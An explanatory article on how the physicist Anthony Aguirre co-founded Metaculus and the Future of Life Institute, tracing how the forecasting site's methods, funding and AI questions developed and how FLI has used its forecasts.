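# Metaculus, Anthony Aguirre and the Future of Life Institute

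## Why Aguirre helped start both organizations, 2014–2017

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that campaigns and funds research on extreme risks from powerful technologies, above all artificial intelligence (AI). Metaculus is a website where people forecast the probability of future events. It combines their forecasts and scores them against what happens. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, helped found both. From the start, FLI focused on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In 2016 Aguirre said that concern about existential risk was also one reason for starting Metaculus.

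EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* lists five founders of FLI: Aguirre, the physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna and the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute* dates the founding to March 2014, while Future of Life Institute's *Our history* dates it to May, the month of a launch event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The launch covered more than AI. CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014), a notice from a sister organization in England, lists the biotechnologist George Church and the geneticist Ting Wu among the panelists and describes FLI's mission as including "safeguarding life and developing optimistic visions of the future". FLI soon turned towards AI. In January 2015 it brought AI researchers together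 in Puerto Rico, and later that year it began a grant program for AI safety.

Aguirre started Metaculus with the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin and Max Wainwright, a former postdoctoral researcher. Sources disagree about when it began. Aguirre told the podcast host Filan (2025) that it started at the same time as FLI, to serve FLI and anyone else planning for the future, which would mean 2014. The EA Forum gives November 2015. By mid-December 2015, Laughlin was inviting readers of an astronomy blog to "our new website Metaculus" (*Listening in*, 2016). On December 30, PAH told fellow variable-star observers about a new project that Laughlin and colleagues were starting (*Scientific prediction markets*, 2015). The idea most likely dates from 2014 and the public site from late 2015, but this is an inference.

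### The argument of the 2016 essay

FLI published Aguirre's case for Metaculus on its website on January 25, 2016. *Predicting the Future (of Life)* (Aguirre, 2016) begins with ordinary decisions, nearly all of which rest on a forecast of what each option would lead to. Insurers can set sensible prices because they know roughly how many drivers will crash, even though they do not know which ones. Effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, can reason similarly by multiplying the size of each harm by its probability and comparing the results.

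This breaks down when nobody will name a probability. Aguirre found the problem "maximally frustrating" in discussions of catastrophic and existential risk. In a conversation he invented to illustrate it, a worried scientist asks an expert how likely it is that rapid warming will turn Earth into Venus. The expert says it is not very likely, and repeats that answer when the scientist offers figures to choose from (0.0001%, 1%, 10%). The highest figure is 100,000 times the lowest, and the sum worth spending on prevention would vary about as widely. Aguirre then added three other risks: an accidental nuclear war, a cult that engineers a virus, and a superintelligent AI that disposes of human decision-makers. An expert could call each of these "not very likely", and a funder would still not know how to divide money among them.

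Small probabilities are hard to estimate because a rare event can usually come about in many ways. Aguirre picked one path and broke it into questions people could answer. For nuclear war, he first asked whether ethnic Russians would hold significant protests in Estonia within five years. If they did, would NATO significantly increase its forces there? Would ten or more demonstrators die? And if there were both more NATO troops and violent protests, would the violence grow into a military conflict?

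Aguirre attached no numbers to these questions. Some invented ones show how the method works. Suppose the chance of protests is 20%. Given protests, suppose the chance of a NATO build-up is 30% and the chance of ten deaths is 10%. Given both of those, suppose the chance of conflict is 5%. Then:

0.20 × 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.0003, or 0.03%

That is about one chance in 3,300 of reaching a military conflict along this path. Nuclear war would require further steps, and other paths would add to the total probability.

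The third question covers deaths given protests, whether or not NATO has sent troops, so multiplying the figures assumes that the build-up and the deaths are independent once protests are under way. They may well be linked. NATO might send troops because demonstrators had died, or the arrival of troops might make the protests bloodier. If the chance of ten deaths were 25% when NATO builds up, the answer would rise to 0.075%. It could be as high as 0.1% if every protest with ten deaths also brought a build-up, or zero if the two never occurred together.

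A mistake in any one step changes the result by the same factor. If the last figure should be 20% instead of 5%, the answer quadruples to 0.12%; if it should be 1%, the answer falls to 0.006%. Errors in the same direction compound, so four estimates that are each double the correct value give a result sixteen times too high. Aguirre granted that such a map of the future would contain serious inaccuracies, but thought a flawed map much better than none. That is often true for deciding how to spend money. An estimate of 0.03% that might be wrong by a factor of ten either way is still more useful than "not very likely", because it rules out 3%. The argument is weaker if the list of paths leaves out the one that matters.

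Nobody can do this sort of analysis on the fly. Aguirre thought that doing it well would take many people pooling what they know, a way to find people who are very good at forecasting, and a system to collect, combine and correct the results. He called these needs "the genesis of the idea for Metaculus". The Good Judgment Project, which the political scientist Philip Tetlock helped lead, had already shown that forecasting is a lasting skill that people can learn. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, funded the project. According to Metaculus, its name comes from the Mentaculus, a fictional probability map of the universe in the Coen brothers' film *A Serious Man*.

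In Slate Star Codex's *Why Not More Excitement About Prediction Aggregation?* (2017), Aguirre said that everyone involved in Metaculus was short of time and that the site ran "on a shoestring", with perhaps a fiftieth of the money Tetlock had spent. Larger grants came later.

### AI among other worries

The essay is good evidence of Aguirre's motives, since he wrote it within weeks of the site's first public appearance, but it is weaker evidence about the site as a whole. Laughlin's early questions, for example, were about planets around other stars, the Californian drought and stock market volatility. In an early success on a physics question, 99 forecasters together gave a 68% chance that the LIGO observatory would announce the discovery of gravitational waves by the end of March 2016, and it did so in February. Aguirre's own questions could be stranger. Three days after the essay appeared,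 he asked whether there would be a total solar eclipse on June 25, 2522. Astronomers are nearly certain of the orbits, so the main uncertainty, as he explained in the question, was whether a surviving civilization would have re-engineered the solar system by then.

AI was one of several risks that worried Aguirre, and at one point it was not the first he named. Ronson interviewed him for the online magazine Inverse in *The Crowd Sees Tomorrow Coming*. The interview dates from 2016 at the earliest, because Aguirre mentioned that AI had already won at Go. Ronson introduced him as a man who worries about AI bringing on the apocalypse, but when Ronson asked which risk people most undervalued, Aguirre named authoritarian governments. He said that he would recently have answered AI, and that it might still be AI, but that he was growing "a little bit more worried" about surveillance states because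 much of the technology for them already existed.

Aguirre said that human-level AI within 15 to 40 years was no longer easy to dismiss, and that its arrival would change human life as deeply as the invention of agriculture had. He wanted Metaculus to help people keep risks in proportion. If an AI catastrophe were a tenth as likely as a climate catastrophe, society should spend about a tenth as much on preventing it. (The rule is rough, since it ignores how far a given sum would reduce each risk.) Aguirre also hoped that a public record of past accuracy would make forecasts harder to dismiss. He argued that anyone can dispute the assumptions in a report on automation, but policymakers might act on a 90% forecast from a site whose 90% forecasts had come true nine times in ten.

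### How Metaculus collects, combines and scores forecasts

To forecast a yes-or-no question on Metaculus, a user reads its written criteria and moves a slider to a probability between 0% and 100%. Users do not buy or sell anything, unlike in a prediction market, where traders bet on outcomes and the price serves as the forecast. Any registered user can propose a question, and moderators choose and edit the ones that are published. When the outcome is known, administrators settle, or "resolve", the question according to its criteria. If the evidence is too unclear, or events have overturned an assumption in the question, they can decline to give an answer, and nobody gets a score.

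The site combines individual forecasts into a "community prediction". In 2017 this was the median, the forecast with half the users above it and half below; today recent forecasts count for more. A median of many forecasts tends to be accurate because individual errors partly cancel, but as Metaculus notes, they cancel only if people do not all lean the same way. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *The Art of Predicting with Anthony Aguirre and Andrew Critch* (2017), Aguirre said that the median did better than almost every individual forecaster.

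Aguirre judged forecasts by two qualities, calibration and sharpness. Calibration is how well stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If someone gives each of 100 events a 90% chance, about 90 should occur. Sharpness is how close forecasts are to 0% or 100%. (His 2016 essay calls this "resolution", a word forecasters now use for the settling of questions.) Either quality is easy to achieve alone, but achieving both takes skill. Someone who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads is perfectly calibrated but not at all sharp, while someone who is certain of winning the lottery is very sharp but terribly calibrated.

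The site's early users were overconfident, at least about events they considered very likely. Aguirre said on the podcast that events they put at 95% happened about 80% of the time. He had told Ronson that 85% or 90% of "99%" events came true, but that events at 1% or 5% happened about as often as forecast. Forecasts further from the extremes also looked better. Science News' *Website tests predictive powers of the hive mind*, written in 2016 when the site had about 1,300 registered users, describes a review of more than 2,000 forecasts in which events at 80% happened about eight times in ten.

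Once a site has enough data to measure such a bias, it can correct for it. The simplest correction would treat a typical user's 95% as 80%. Aguirre and his colleagues had tried this and had also tried giving more weight to users with better records. Both methods beat the plain median. By July 2017 the site was combining predictions with a more careful method of this kind, but it showed the result only after a question had closed, because users who could see the better number might copy it.

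A common way to score a single forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where 1 stands for yes, 0 stands for no, and lower scores are better. One early Metaculus question, *By July 1, 2016 will a 'biohacker' create a new life form*, concerned an amateur biologist making an organism that would enter the ecosystem. The community prediction from 98 forecasters was 11%, and the answer was no, so the Brier score is 0.11 × 0.11 = 0.0121. If the answer had been yes, the score would have been 0.89 × 0.89, or about 0.79. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Metaculus users put the chance that Britain would vote to leave the European Union at 32%, and it did, so that forecast scores about 0.46.

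A score of 0.0121 is excellent, but one question proves little. If 11% was the right probability, about one in nine such questions should end in a yes and a poor score. Only an average over many questions is informative. Laughlin's later post *Metaculus* reports an average of 0.117 across all the yes-or-no questions the site had settled by then.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of a biohacker's organism is 11%. Reporting 11% gives an expected score of about 0.098. Reporting 1% would give a better score if the answer were no, but the expected score would worsen to about 0.108. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper". Metaculus now uses a different proper rule. According to its *Scores FAQ*, all its scores are based on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, which penalizes confident mistakes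 very heavily.

In 2021 *Mantic Monday*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, objected that an older Metaculus points system rewarded people for forecasting on as many questions as possible, even if they added only noise. Aguirre defended the design, arguing that Metaculus becomes more useful as people make more forecasts, so a small reward for taking part was worth having.

Metaculus later added "conditional pairs", which resemble the steps of the Estonia chain. Users estimate the probability of one event if another happens, and again if it does not. Administrators then cancel the forecast whose condition was not met. This makes the later steps of a chain very hard to test. With the invented numbers above, protests, a NATO build-up and ten deaths would all occur only 0.6% of the time, so Metaculus would almost never score a forecast of what follows from them.

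### Can a crowd judge extinction?

Andrew Critch, Aguirre's fellow guest on the 2017 podcast, raised a more basic doubt. Critch was then on leave from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and had earlier worked as an algorithmic stock trader. He valued systems like Metaculus but thought one could sometimes tell in advance that a crowd would be wrong. In his view, a crowd's combined answer to a hard question probably contains some wisdom if everyone has spent a solid hour on it, but almost nobody has spent that long on the hard question of human extinction.

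Critch used asteroids as an example of a mistake about extinction that people can spot quickly. Films have made them a familiar threat, but a few minutes' thought about how many centuries have passed without such a disaster shows that one is very unlikely to end humanity in the next hundred years. He put the chance of avoiding it at 99.99%. Other mistakes about extinction take longer to spot, and he did not think expertise in AI or nuclear engineering protected anyone from making them. He would rather pool the views of people who were known to forecast well or who had thought about the question at length.

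Earlier in the conversation, Aguirre had said that running Metaculus showed him that some people know a tremendous amount about a subject but forecast it terribly, while others who know less do much better because they are comfortable with statistics and used to checking themselves. People who had forecast well up to some date also kept doing better than others afterwards, so their records were not just luck. A site with 10,000 users could find 100 strong forecasters by picking out the best 1%. Ideally it would combine their skill with the knowledge of specialists, which Aguirre called "something that we're aspiring to do".

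This answers part of the objection, because selection can remove careless forecasters. But the site has to select on questions that resolve within a few months or years, and no track record can directly establish whether skill at those questions carries over to forecasting extinction. Catastrophes are also rare. If one has a 0.01% chance each year, a forecaster would need around 10,000 comparable questions to expect even one yes. And selection alone does not get anyone to spend the hour that Critch thought necessary.

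Aguirre and Critch agreed that accurate forecasts about AI might be dangerous in themselves. Aguirre recalled that when the site first took on AI questions, he and his colleagues had wondered whether success would be a problem. If Metaculus ever convinced him that superintelligence was very likely within ten years, he would want to think through how governments and companies might react before "shouting that information from the rooftops". Critch advised taking such a finding first to three trusted people who reason well about extinction, and then to a slowly widening circle. By 2017, Aguirre's concern about existential risk shaped how he thought about handling the site's AI forecasts, as well as why he wanted them.

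## How AI became a main subject at Metaculus, 2018–2024

Metaculus had a long-range question about human-level AI within about a year of the site's first appearance. On December 1, 2016, *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016) proposed a contest between a machine and three people. Metaculus lists the author only as "Anthony". He is very probably Aguirre, who was writing other questions for the site that year, but this is an inference.

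The contest is an exam whose rules appear in *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*, a copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold with an earlier deadline. Three expert interviewers spend two hours questioning the machine and three graduate students, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. All four get the same questions, which the interviewers choose to favor the humans. They can use the internet but cannot ask anyone else for help. About 2,800 people have made forecasts, and the community prediction has reached 96%.

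Many more AI questions followed. One possible reason is Aguirre's worry about existential risk, but some of the site's funders and many of its users shared it. The order of events helps to distinguish his influence from theirs.

### The Ragnarök series

The first large set of questions about catastrophes came from Tamay Besiroglu, whose *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) covered nuclear war, pandemics, climate disasters, AI and nanotechnology. Besiroglu also discussed indirect ways to estimate the danger, such as the Doomsday argument, which tries to infer from our place in human history how long humanity will last.

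The lead question, *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018), opened on October 11, 2018, and requires the fall to happen within a five-year period. Other questions divide the problem into steps, much as Aguirre's 2016 essay had done for nuclear war. The first step is what would cause such a catastrophe, and the next is whether, given that cause, it would kill nearly everyone. The AI version of the last step, in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), opened on January 13, 2019. Forecasters estimate the probability that an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the population by 95% or more.

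AI stands out at the last step, from catastrophe to near-extinction. By September 2023, forecasts weighted by users' past accuracy implied a 6.16% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3.39% chance that AI would nearly wipe out humanity. For nuclear war, the figures were 2.86% and 0.06%. By these estimates, AI was about twice as likely as nuclear war to cause a catastrophe, but more than 50 times as likely to nearly wipe out humanity. The unweighted community prediction for the last step has since been lower, at 30% for AI, but that is still far above the 1% for climate. Such numbers would give someone who cares mainly about extinction reason to ask more about AI.

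Aguirre was giving interviews on the same subjects as this series, though he did not write it. In March 2019 he appeared on the forecasting podcast NonProphets (*Ep. 73*, 2019) and spent about eight minutes on forecasting AI. Other topics included the founding of Metaculus, FLI, space weather and vacuum decay (a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state).

### What would settle an AGI question

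The first of the site's two main questions about the date of AGI opened on January 18, 2020. Its text, in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), cites a survey of AI researchers. Half gave human-level machine intelligence at least an even chance by 2040, while a fifth thought it would not have an even chance until 2100 or later. The author hoped that Metaculus users could narrow this range.

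The answer is the date on which somebody first publicly describes a single AI system that can do all of the following:

- Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for a program that judges cannot tell from a person in typed conversation.
- Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas. These are sentences in which a reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. In "Ann thanked Beth because she had helped", "she" is Beth. Change "helped" to "received help" and "she" becomes Ann.
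- Do as well as the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions exam, working from images of the pages. In 2016 that meant a score of 600. The training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams.
- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system also has to be "unified". It should be able to explain its answer to an exam problem, for example, or describe its progress in the game. This requirement rules out combining four specialized programs and calling the result general.

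Since one system has to pass every test, the date depends on the last test it passes. If AI could handle the conversation, the sentences and the exam by 2024, but nobody trained the same system to play the game until 2027, the answer would be 2027. Two of the tests also depend on how developers train a system, not just on what it can do. A language model trained on much of the internet may well have ten SAT exams in its training data, which would rule it out however good it was at mathematics. Few companies have a commercial reason to train a system to play an Atari game from the 1980s.

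A public demonstration can settle the question, as can a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system would pass. If people disagree, the question's author picks two AI experts, and the three decide by majority vote. This is a sensible way to close a dispute, but it leaves a lot to one person's judgment. The author appears in the text only as "him", so it is unclear whether Aguirre wrote the question.

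The four tests also require much less than AGI in the usual sense of AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. According to the question, a typical college graduate could pass them easily. One version of the wording still used the same tests to define "an artificial general intelligence", without the word "weakly".

The second main question has stricter criteria. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the Metaculus criteria, the system has to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to expose the machine and participants can exchange text, images and audio. The tests in this version need only be ones that "at least some humans" can pass. Definitions like these greatly affect the forecast. On October 31, 2022, Metaculus users gave the weaker system an even chance by 2028 and the stronger one an even chance by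 2040, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* The phrase "the Metaculus date for AGI" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies the question.

In May 2020 Metaculus opened one of its simpler AI questions, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. It was about a public bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected a machine to pass, and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, who did not.

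### What the funders paid for

Effective altruism (EA) funds paid for some of the site's early growth. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's long-term prospects, explained two grants to Aguirre in its reports *April 2019* (2019) and *April 2020* (2020). *May-August 2021* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021) describes two grants to Metaculus from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the EA movement itself.

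Open Philanthropy later provided much larger sums. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna finance this grantmaker mainly through their foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* (2024) lists both its general grants and its first contract, and Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development* (2022) gives the date of the contract.

| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose | Reserved for AI work? |
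|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Long-Term Future Fund | $70,000 | Expanding the site and its community | No |
| July 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $100,000 | Forecasts about machine learning | Yes |
| April 2020 | Long-Term Future Fund | $65,000 | Making the site useful to EA and other organizations | No |
| 2021 | EA Infrastructure Fund (Daniel and colleagues) | $308,043 | Staff, tournaments and a question writer | No; AI was one topic of several |
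| May 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $5,500,000 | Improving the platform and services | No |
| April 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $3,000,000 | Improving the platform | No |
| April 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $2,750,000 | Improving the platform | No |
| Probably after April 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $532,400 | Tournaments between language models and people | Yes |

These awards add up to about $12.3 million. The funders reserved $632,400 of it, or about 5%, for AI work. Most of that went to tournaments that test how well language models forecast, on questions that need not be about AI. Only the $100,000 contract paid Metaculus specifically for forecasts about AI. Carl Shulman, an outside investigator, recommended the contract, and Open Philanthropy placed it within its work on the risks of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy also paid another forecasting company, Hypermind, $121,124 to work with Metaculus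 on an AI tournament, according to Open Philanthropy's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament*.

The 5% figure understates the funders' interest in AI. Open Philanthropy made its $5.5 million grant in the hope of better planning tools in areas "such as mitigating extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens". It gave AI and biosecurity as examples again in 2023 and 2024. An organization that hopes to renew a grant like this has a reason to produce good forecasts about AI, even if the funder never requires them.

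The smaller grants show more directly how money could affect the choice of questions. In 2019 Aguirre applied for $150,000, naming "(especially) EA-related communities" among the people Metaculus should serve first. He also wanted to link questions into a network so that news about one event could change the forecasts for others, an idea close to the map of the future in his 2016 essay. Oliver Habryka, who wrote up the grant for the Long-Term Future Fund, praised the team for helping organizations that worked on existential risk, including with a private version of the site for AI questions. But he worried that nobody worked on Metaculus full time, and recommended less than half of what Aguirre asked for.

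By April 2020 Besiroglu, who wrote the Ragnarök series, was working on the site full time, as the "champion" that the fund had wanted. Habryka now thought Metaculus's question writers were much better than the Good Judgment Project's at producing forecasts that mattered to people concerned with global catastrophes. In 2021 the EA Infrastructure Fund paid for a full-time author of "EA-relevant" questions. Its examples of subjects included animal welfare, climate change and global poverty as well as AI and biosecurity.

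Money was probably not the original cause, because the parity question and the start of the Ragnarök series came before any of these grants. By January 2020, when the first AGI-date question opened, the awards came to only $170,000. Money is a better explanation for what happened in 2022. In September, four months after the $5.5 million grant, Metaculus (2022) announced that it was building an AI forecasting team under Lawrence Phillips and hiring for three more posts. The *Forecasting Newsletter September 2022* (2022) guessed that the grant was paying for the team. That is plausible, since Metaculus's chief executive, Gaia Dempsey, called the grant "core funding" in a review of the year and said it had allowed the company to expand. Dempsey listed AI forecasting as one of four new teams, alongside leadership, engineering and design.

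The incentive to focus on AI may have grown since then. Open Philanthropy's successor, Coefficient Giving, closed its Forecasting Fund on March 30, 2026. It still makes some forecasting grants through other funds, and the one example it gives is for AI.

### How the users could affect the forecasts

Aguirre has written of "heavy overlap between the Metaculus and EA communities". This could affect which questions appear on the site, since people tend to propose questions they care about and moderators choose from those proposals. Users also choose which questions to spend time on, so a question that interests effective altruists is likely to attract more forecasts and comments than an equally important one that does not.

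The overlap could affect the forecasts too. Suppose 60 effective altruists each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30%, and 40 other people each put it at 5%. The median is 30%. If 25 of the effective altruists lose interest and leave, the median drops to 5%, although nobody has changed their mind. Real opinions are much less uniform, but the community prediction can still depend on who takes part.

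Some evidence suggests that Metaculus users think more like effective altruists than like AI researchers in general. In October 2022, they gave even odds that the stronger AGI system would arrive by 2040. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* compares this with the forecast of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, who gave the same date for "transformative" AI. Three expert surveys from 2017 to 2019 gave dates between 2060 and 2068. But the surveys used different definitions and were three to five years older, and AI had improved a great deal in the meantime. The gap could mean that the community leans towards early dates, but it would also appear if Metaculus users had simply kept up with the news.

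Aguirre replied that most of the top forecasters know the arguments about AI risk and have excellent track records. He thought Metaculus was a pretty good guide to what well-informed people with good records believed on such a question. This is a good answer to the charge that the forecasters are naive, but a weaker one to the charge that they think alike, because they could all have learned the arguments from the same place. Their records also come mostly from questions that resolve much sooner.

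Aguirre accepted that any forecasting system has incentives that skew its forecasts. On questions about extinction, one such incentive favours low probabilities. A user who gives a low probability gains points if humanity survives and loses none if it doesn't, because nobody will be left to score the forecast. Some users have joked about this on the site. It is hard to know how many act on it, but some of the bias in these forecasts may be towards understating the risk.

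### The rest of the site, and the 2022 charter

Metaculus's busiest periods often had little to do with AI. In February 2020, a month after the first AGI-date question, it began a series of prizes for questions, forecasts and analysis about COVID-19. The prizes were named after Li Wenliang, the Wuhan doctor who had warned colleagues about the virus. Metaculus later ran a yearlong tournament with the Virginia Department of Health. According to Metaculus's *AI Progress Essay Contest*, the forecasts gave officials early warning about new variants and helped them decide how many virus samples to sequence.

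After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Metaculus opened a tournament on the war within 48 hours. It also recruited more than 30 candidates for a new team of professional forecasters and worked with the nuclear security expert Peter Scoblic on early warnings of Russian nuclear use. Dempsey reported 13 new tournaments in 2022, on subjects including biosecurity, mpox and space, with a total of $77,500 in prizes. That year, Improve the News, a project of FLI co-founder Max Tegmark, placed Metaculus forecasts in more than 800 news articles. *Metaculus launches the Forecasting Our World In Data project* describes another tournament, which covered 30 measures of human progress, from carbon dioxide emissions to nuclear stockpiles, up to 100 years ahead.

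In September 2022 Metaculus became a public-benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to stated public goals. It promised to develop the communities of people who forecast and study forecasting, to inform the decisions of organizations that serve the public good, and to give the public more access to forecasts. Neither AI nor existential risk appears in these goals.

In the same announcement, Dempsey said that the company's mission was to help people with "the world's most important and complex challenges", and that its four main areas were biosecurity, nuclear security, climate change and AI. Aguirre's 2016 essay had used the same four dangers as examples. Most people who study catastrophic risk would produce a similar list, so Dempsey did not necessarily take it from Aguirre. But the match suggests that concern about catastrophes in general explains the site's choice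 of subjects better than concern about AI alone.

AI still got special treatment, since Dempsey used the announcement to introduce the new team. Dempsey thought AI brought "both enormous risks and opportunities" and that people would need help to get through the transition. Metaculus gave milder reasons for its AI Progress Essay Contest, which offered $6,500 in prizes. It wanted to encourage careful thinking that made use of forecasts, find the best thinkers and forecasters on AI, and give people a place to discuss when transformative AI might arrive and what it would do. It asked for essays because a probability alone does not show what is driving it or what anyone should do about it. Metaculus did not mention catastrophe among its reasons, but it promised to share the entries with a global community "focused on risks posed by AI".

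By 2024 Metaculus was asking what would happen after AGI as well as when it would come. Its series *Five Years After AGI*, which began on July 22, 2024, has 33 questions on topics such as who would hold power and whether some scientific advances would backfire. Forecasters must assume that AGI has not caused human extinction unless a question specifies otherwise. Metaculus warned that even without extinction, poor planning could "lock humanity into a downward trajectory".

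## What FLI has done with the forecasts, 2021–2025

In January 2022, FLI ran a contest inviting people to design a plausible and attractive future that included AGI. It advertised a prize fund of more than $100,000, but the prizes in the announcement add up to at most $70,000, including $20,000 for the winner. Two and a half years later, Metaculus began a series on much the same subject, the world five years after AGI.

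The rules of this Worldbuilding Contest described a world in 2045 where AGI had existed for at least five years and was transforming one industry after another. The US, the EU and China had kept an uneasy balance of power, and there had been no major wars or other global catastrophes. Entrants had to explain how the world got there. They submitted a timeline starting in 2022, two short stories, a piece of art, music or video, and answers to 14 questions, such as how their world had kept AGI under control. FLI hoped to find ideas for its policy work, since several of its policy projects had come out of a similar event in 2019.

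### The 20% forecast

FLI posted the announcement on the EA Forum, where several readers thought this world was far too calm. One expected superintelligence, AI far more capable than any group of people, within a couple of years of AGI, and a complete upheaval soon afterwards. On that view, no plausible story could follow the rules. Another reader worried about the lessons FLI might draw. If someone had asked for optimistic stories about COVID-19 in January 2020, the writers would have imagined a milder virus and better vaccines, and a government that planned around those stories would have chosen the wrong lockdowns. People writing about AGI could make the same mistake by assuming it will be easy to control.

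Aguirre, who had helped choose the rules, replied that he wanted a scenario that was "interesting (AGI) but not too interesting". He had kept most of the world as it was to vary one thing at a time. He also argued that "takeoff", the step from AGI to superintelligence, might not be quick. Metaculus gave about a 20% chance that it would take more than 60 months.

This is a reasonable answer on the speed of takeoff, because FLI had asked for a plausible future, not the most likely one, and people often plan for events with a 20% chance. But the 20% covers only the speed. If the great powers had a 50% chance (an invented figure) of getting through a slow takeoff without a major war or a sudden shift in power, the chance of a slow takeoff that avoids both would be 10%.

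The forecast also depends on its starting point. Aguirre did not name the question, but two fit his description. *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (Metaculus, 2020) is about a superintelligent "oracle". *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) opened just before the contest. Both start from weak AGI, which only has to pass a few tests such as a school mathematics exam and an Atari game. Such a system could exist for years before anyone built a superintelligence. The gap would probably be much shorter for an AGI that was already transforming every industry. So 20% is probably too high for the world FLI described, unless "AGI" means something fairly modest.

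One reader defended the rules by suggesting such a meaning. Suppose the world economy doubles in eight years, growing about 9% a year, and then doubles again in two. If AGI is the technology that exists halfway through the first doubling, four years remain in that doubling and two in the next, so the world would have at least six years with AGI before growth became too fast to imagine.

Another critic doubted the forecast itself, arguing that people who expect a sudden upheaval have little reason to collect Metaculus points that would soon be worthless, so the forecasts might come mostly from people who do not expect one. Aguirre replied that users stake nothing when they forecast. The critic accepted this, but also worried that people who focus on questions that will not close for decades may have no track record.

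In the second half of 2026, Metaculus users still considered a slow takeoff possible. They expected about 28 months between weak AGI and superintelligence, with a 25% chance of more than 117 months. The chance of more than 60 months must therefore be above 25%, slightly higher than the figure Aguirre cited.

Aguirre was defending rules that FLI had already published, and the announcement does not mention Metaculus. The forecast may have influenced the rules, but the exchange shows only that he found it useful in an argument.

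### The pause letter and "surprisingly little"

In March 2023 FLI published an open letter that called on AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In an interview that appeared in February 2025, Aguirre told Filan that FLI began to act more as an advocate with this letter. FLI had started as a more academic group that funded research and brought people together, and although it had taken positions before, such as opposing autonomous weapons, those did not conflict as directly with the aims of the major AI companies. By the time of the interview, FLI wanted governments to license the most advanced systems and still wanted a pause on developing AGI.

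The case for the pause was based on what AI could already do and how little anyone had planned for stronger systems, and did not depend on a date for AGI. Aguirre did not mention Metaculus when he described the pause letter, FLI's best-known campaign, to Filan.

When Filan asked how useful Metaculus had been to FLI, Aguirre answered "surprisingly little". He said that once people have defined a question carefully, it hardly ever matters whether the answer is 70% or 80%. The numbers rarely surprised him, and he had learned more from the work that comes before them: deciding what one needs to know to make a decision, turning that into questions with clear answers, and keeping track of who forecasts well.

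For example, suppose a charity near a border can move its equipment to safety for $5,000. If it leaves the equipment in place and a war breaks out, it will lose $100,000 worth. The expected loss from leaving it is the probability of war times $100,000, so the charity should move the equipment if that probability is above 5%.

| Chance of war | Expected loss from staying | Cost of moving | Better choice |
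|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,000 | $5,000 | Stay |
| 10% | $10,000 | $5,000 | Move |
| 70% | $70,000 | $5,000 | Move |
| 80% | $80,000 | $5,000 | Move |

The difference between 70% and 80% would matter only if moving cost between $70,000 and $80,000. Differences between small probabilities matter more often, because many precautions cost much less than the disasters they prevent. Aguirre made the same point about 1% and 10%. He also gave a real example of a forecast that mattered. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Metaculus gave a much higher chance of war than most people did, and he thought some people had left the country because of the forecast.

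AGI dates were another exception. Aguirre said that many people in AI take the Metaculus forecasts seriously, and that it makes "quite a big difference" to work on AI safety whether the forecast is 2030 or 2035. For example, FLI pays for doctoral fellowships in AI safety. A student who starts a five-year doctorate in 2025 would finish as AGI arrived if it came in 2030, but would have five years to use the training if it came in 2035.

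In 2016 Aguirre hoped that a good record would persuade policymakers to act on forecasts. Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that politicians are still hard to convince, while effective altruists and their allies, who do much of the AI safety work, are easy to convince. If that is right, the forecasts have mainly reached people who were already worried about AI.

### The dates in "Keep the Future Human"

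Aguirre (2025) used the AGI dates in *Keep the Future Human*, published on March 5, 2025, to argue that governments should prevent companies from building AGI and superintelligence. He proposed limits on the computing power used for AI systems, strict legal liability for the most dangerous systems, and safety rules that tighten as systems become more capable.

The essay mentions Metaculus twice. In the summary, Aguirre listed reasons to expect AGI soon, including the money going into AI, the views of company leaders and the growing use of AI to improve AI. He also wrote that "expert predictors with proven track-records" gave a 25% chance of AGI "by some definition" within one to two years and a 50% chance within two to five, and referred readers to Metaculus's "weak" and "full" AGI questions. In a footnote about ways to restore trust in information, he listed Metaculus and prediction markets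 as efforts at "grounding discourse in falsifiable predictions".

Aguirre did not disclose in the essay's text that he had helped found Metaculus. The acknowledgments state only that his opinions are not the official position of FLI or any other organization he belongs to. A biography on the essay's website, *We must not build AI to replace humans*, does describe him as "a creator of" Metaculus.

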